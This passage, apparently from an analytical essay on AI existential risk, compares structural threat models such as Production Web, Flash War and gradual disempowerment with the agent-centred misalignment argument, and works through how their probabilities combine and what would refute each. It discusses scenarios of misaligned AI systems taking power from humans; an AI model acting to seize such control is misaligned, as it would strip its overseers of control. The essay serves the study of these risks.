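| Production Web (2021) | The firms' opaque objectives are the untied optimisers | Weak, because the ending relies on those objectives | Competition explains why firms keep using misaligned managers | Built in |
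| Flash War | Only by calling a policy of deterrence an optimiser | Strong, because a faithful system can make the fatal mistake | A race may explain why leaders trust poor systems | Two |
| Critch's 2024 account | Industries that don't need people are the untied optimisers | Strong if ordinary short-sightedness is enough | Weak, because AI may be serving its users | Two, unless committed successionists are the main cause |
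| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions are the untied optimisers | Strong if the institutions escape their leaders' control | It may prepare the way for a takeover | Two, with a link |
| Accumulative hypothesis | Weak, because many unrelated harms add up | Strong, though misuse does much of the damage | A misaligned system could be one of the harms | Two, with misuse as a large part |

Flash War and gradual disempowerment are both separate from the agent-centred argument, but they may not belong together. Flash War depends on speed and threats, while gradual disempowerment depends on people's labour losing its value. "Structural" might be a label shared by two or three programmes.

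### What changes with the answer

The first practical difference is in how to combine probabilities. Suppose one adviser estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, and another estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe from gradual disempowerment. If both are describing the same danger, the total chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the dangers are separate and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. The dangers could also share a cause. If both catastrophes can happen only under intense competition, which has a 40% chance of occurring, and each then has an independent 25% chance, each adviser's figure is still 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.4 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.75), or 17.5%.

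The difference between 17.5% and 19% hardly matters, but the minister's options differ between the two cases. With the shared premise, a treaty that halved the chance of intense competition would halve both risks and cut the total to 8.75%. If competition mattered only to gradual disempowerment, the same treaty would cut the total only to 14.5%.

The answer also determines which objections each side has to answer. Critics of the agent-centred argument often point out that current AI systems mostly do what people ask. If there are two programmes, a defender of gradual disempowerment can accept this without giving up their argument. Critics of gradual disempowerment ask why rich and powerful people would let their power slip away. Carlsmith doesn't have to answer that, because in his argument AI systems take the power. If the two arguments share a single core, each side has to answer the other's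 objections too, and explain why ruthless corporations haven't already ended human control.

If the weak structural claim is built into the agent-centred argument, defenders of that argument must also answer people who doubt that a sensible company would deploy a system it didn't trust. If they reply that it would because its rivals would, they are making a claim about markets and need evidence about markets to support it.

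The largest difference is in what counts as refutation. If years of testing make researchers confident that AI systems faithfully serve their principals, then with two programmes the agent-centred argument is refuted, and its supporters can't cite gradual disempowerment as proof that they were right all along. With a single core, they can replace the misaligned agent with the automated firm and describe the change as an adjustment to the protective belt. Lakatos would accept that only if the change led to new predictions and some of them came true.

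The one-programme core would be seriously undermined only if people delegated widely and for a long time to powerful systems and institutions that no longer needed them, and still stayed in charge. Finding that out would take decades. The weak structural claim could fail much sooner, for instance if careful AI companies held back risky systems year after year and kept their customers. The agent-centred argument would then need another explanation for why people deploy dangerous systems, such as overconfidence, but the Production Web would lose the competitive pressure that drives it.
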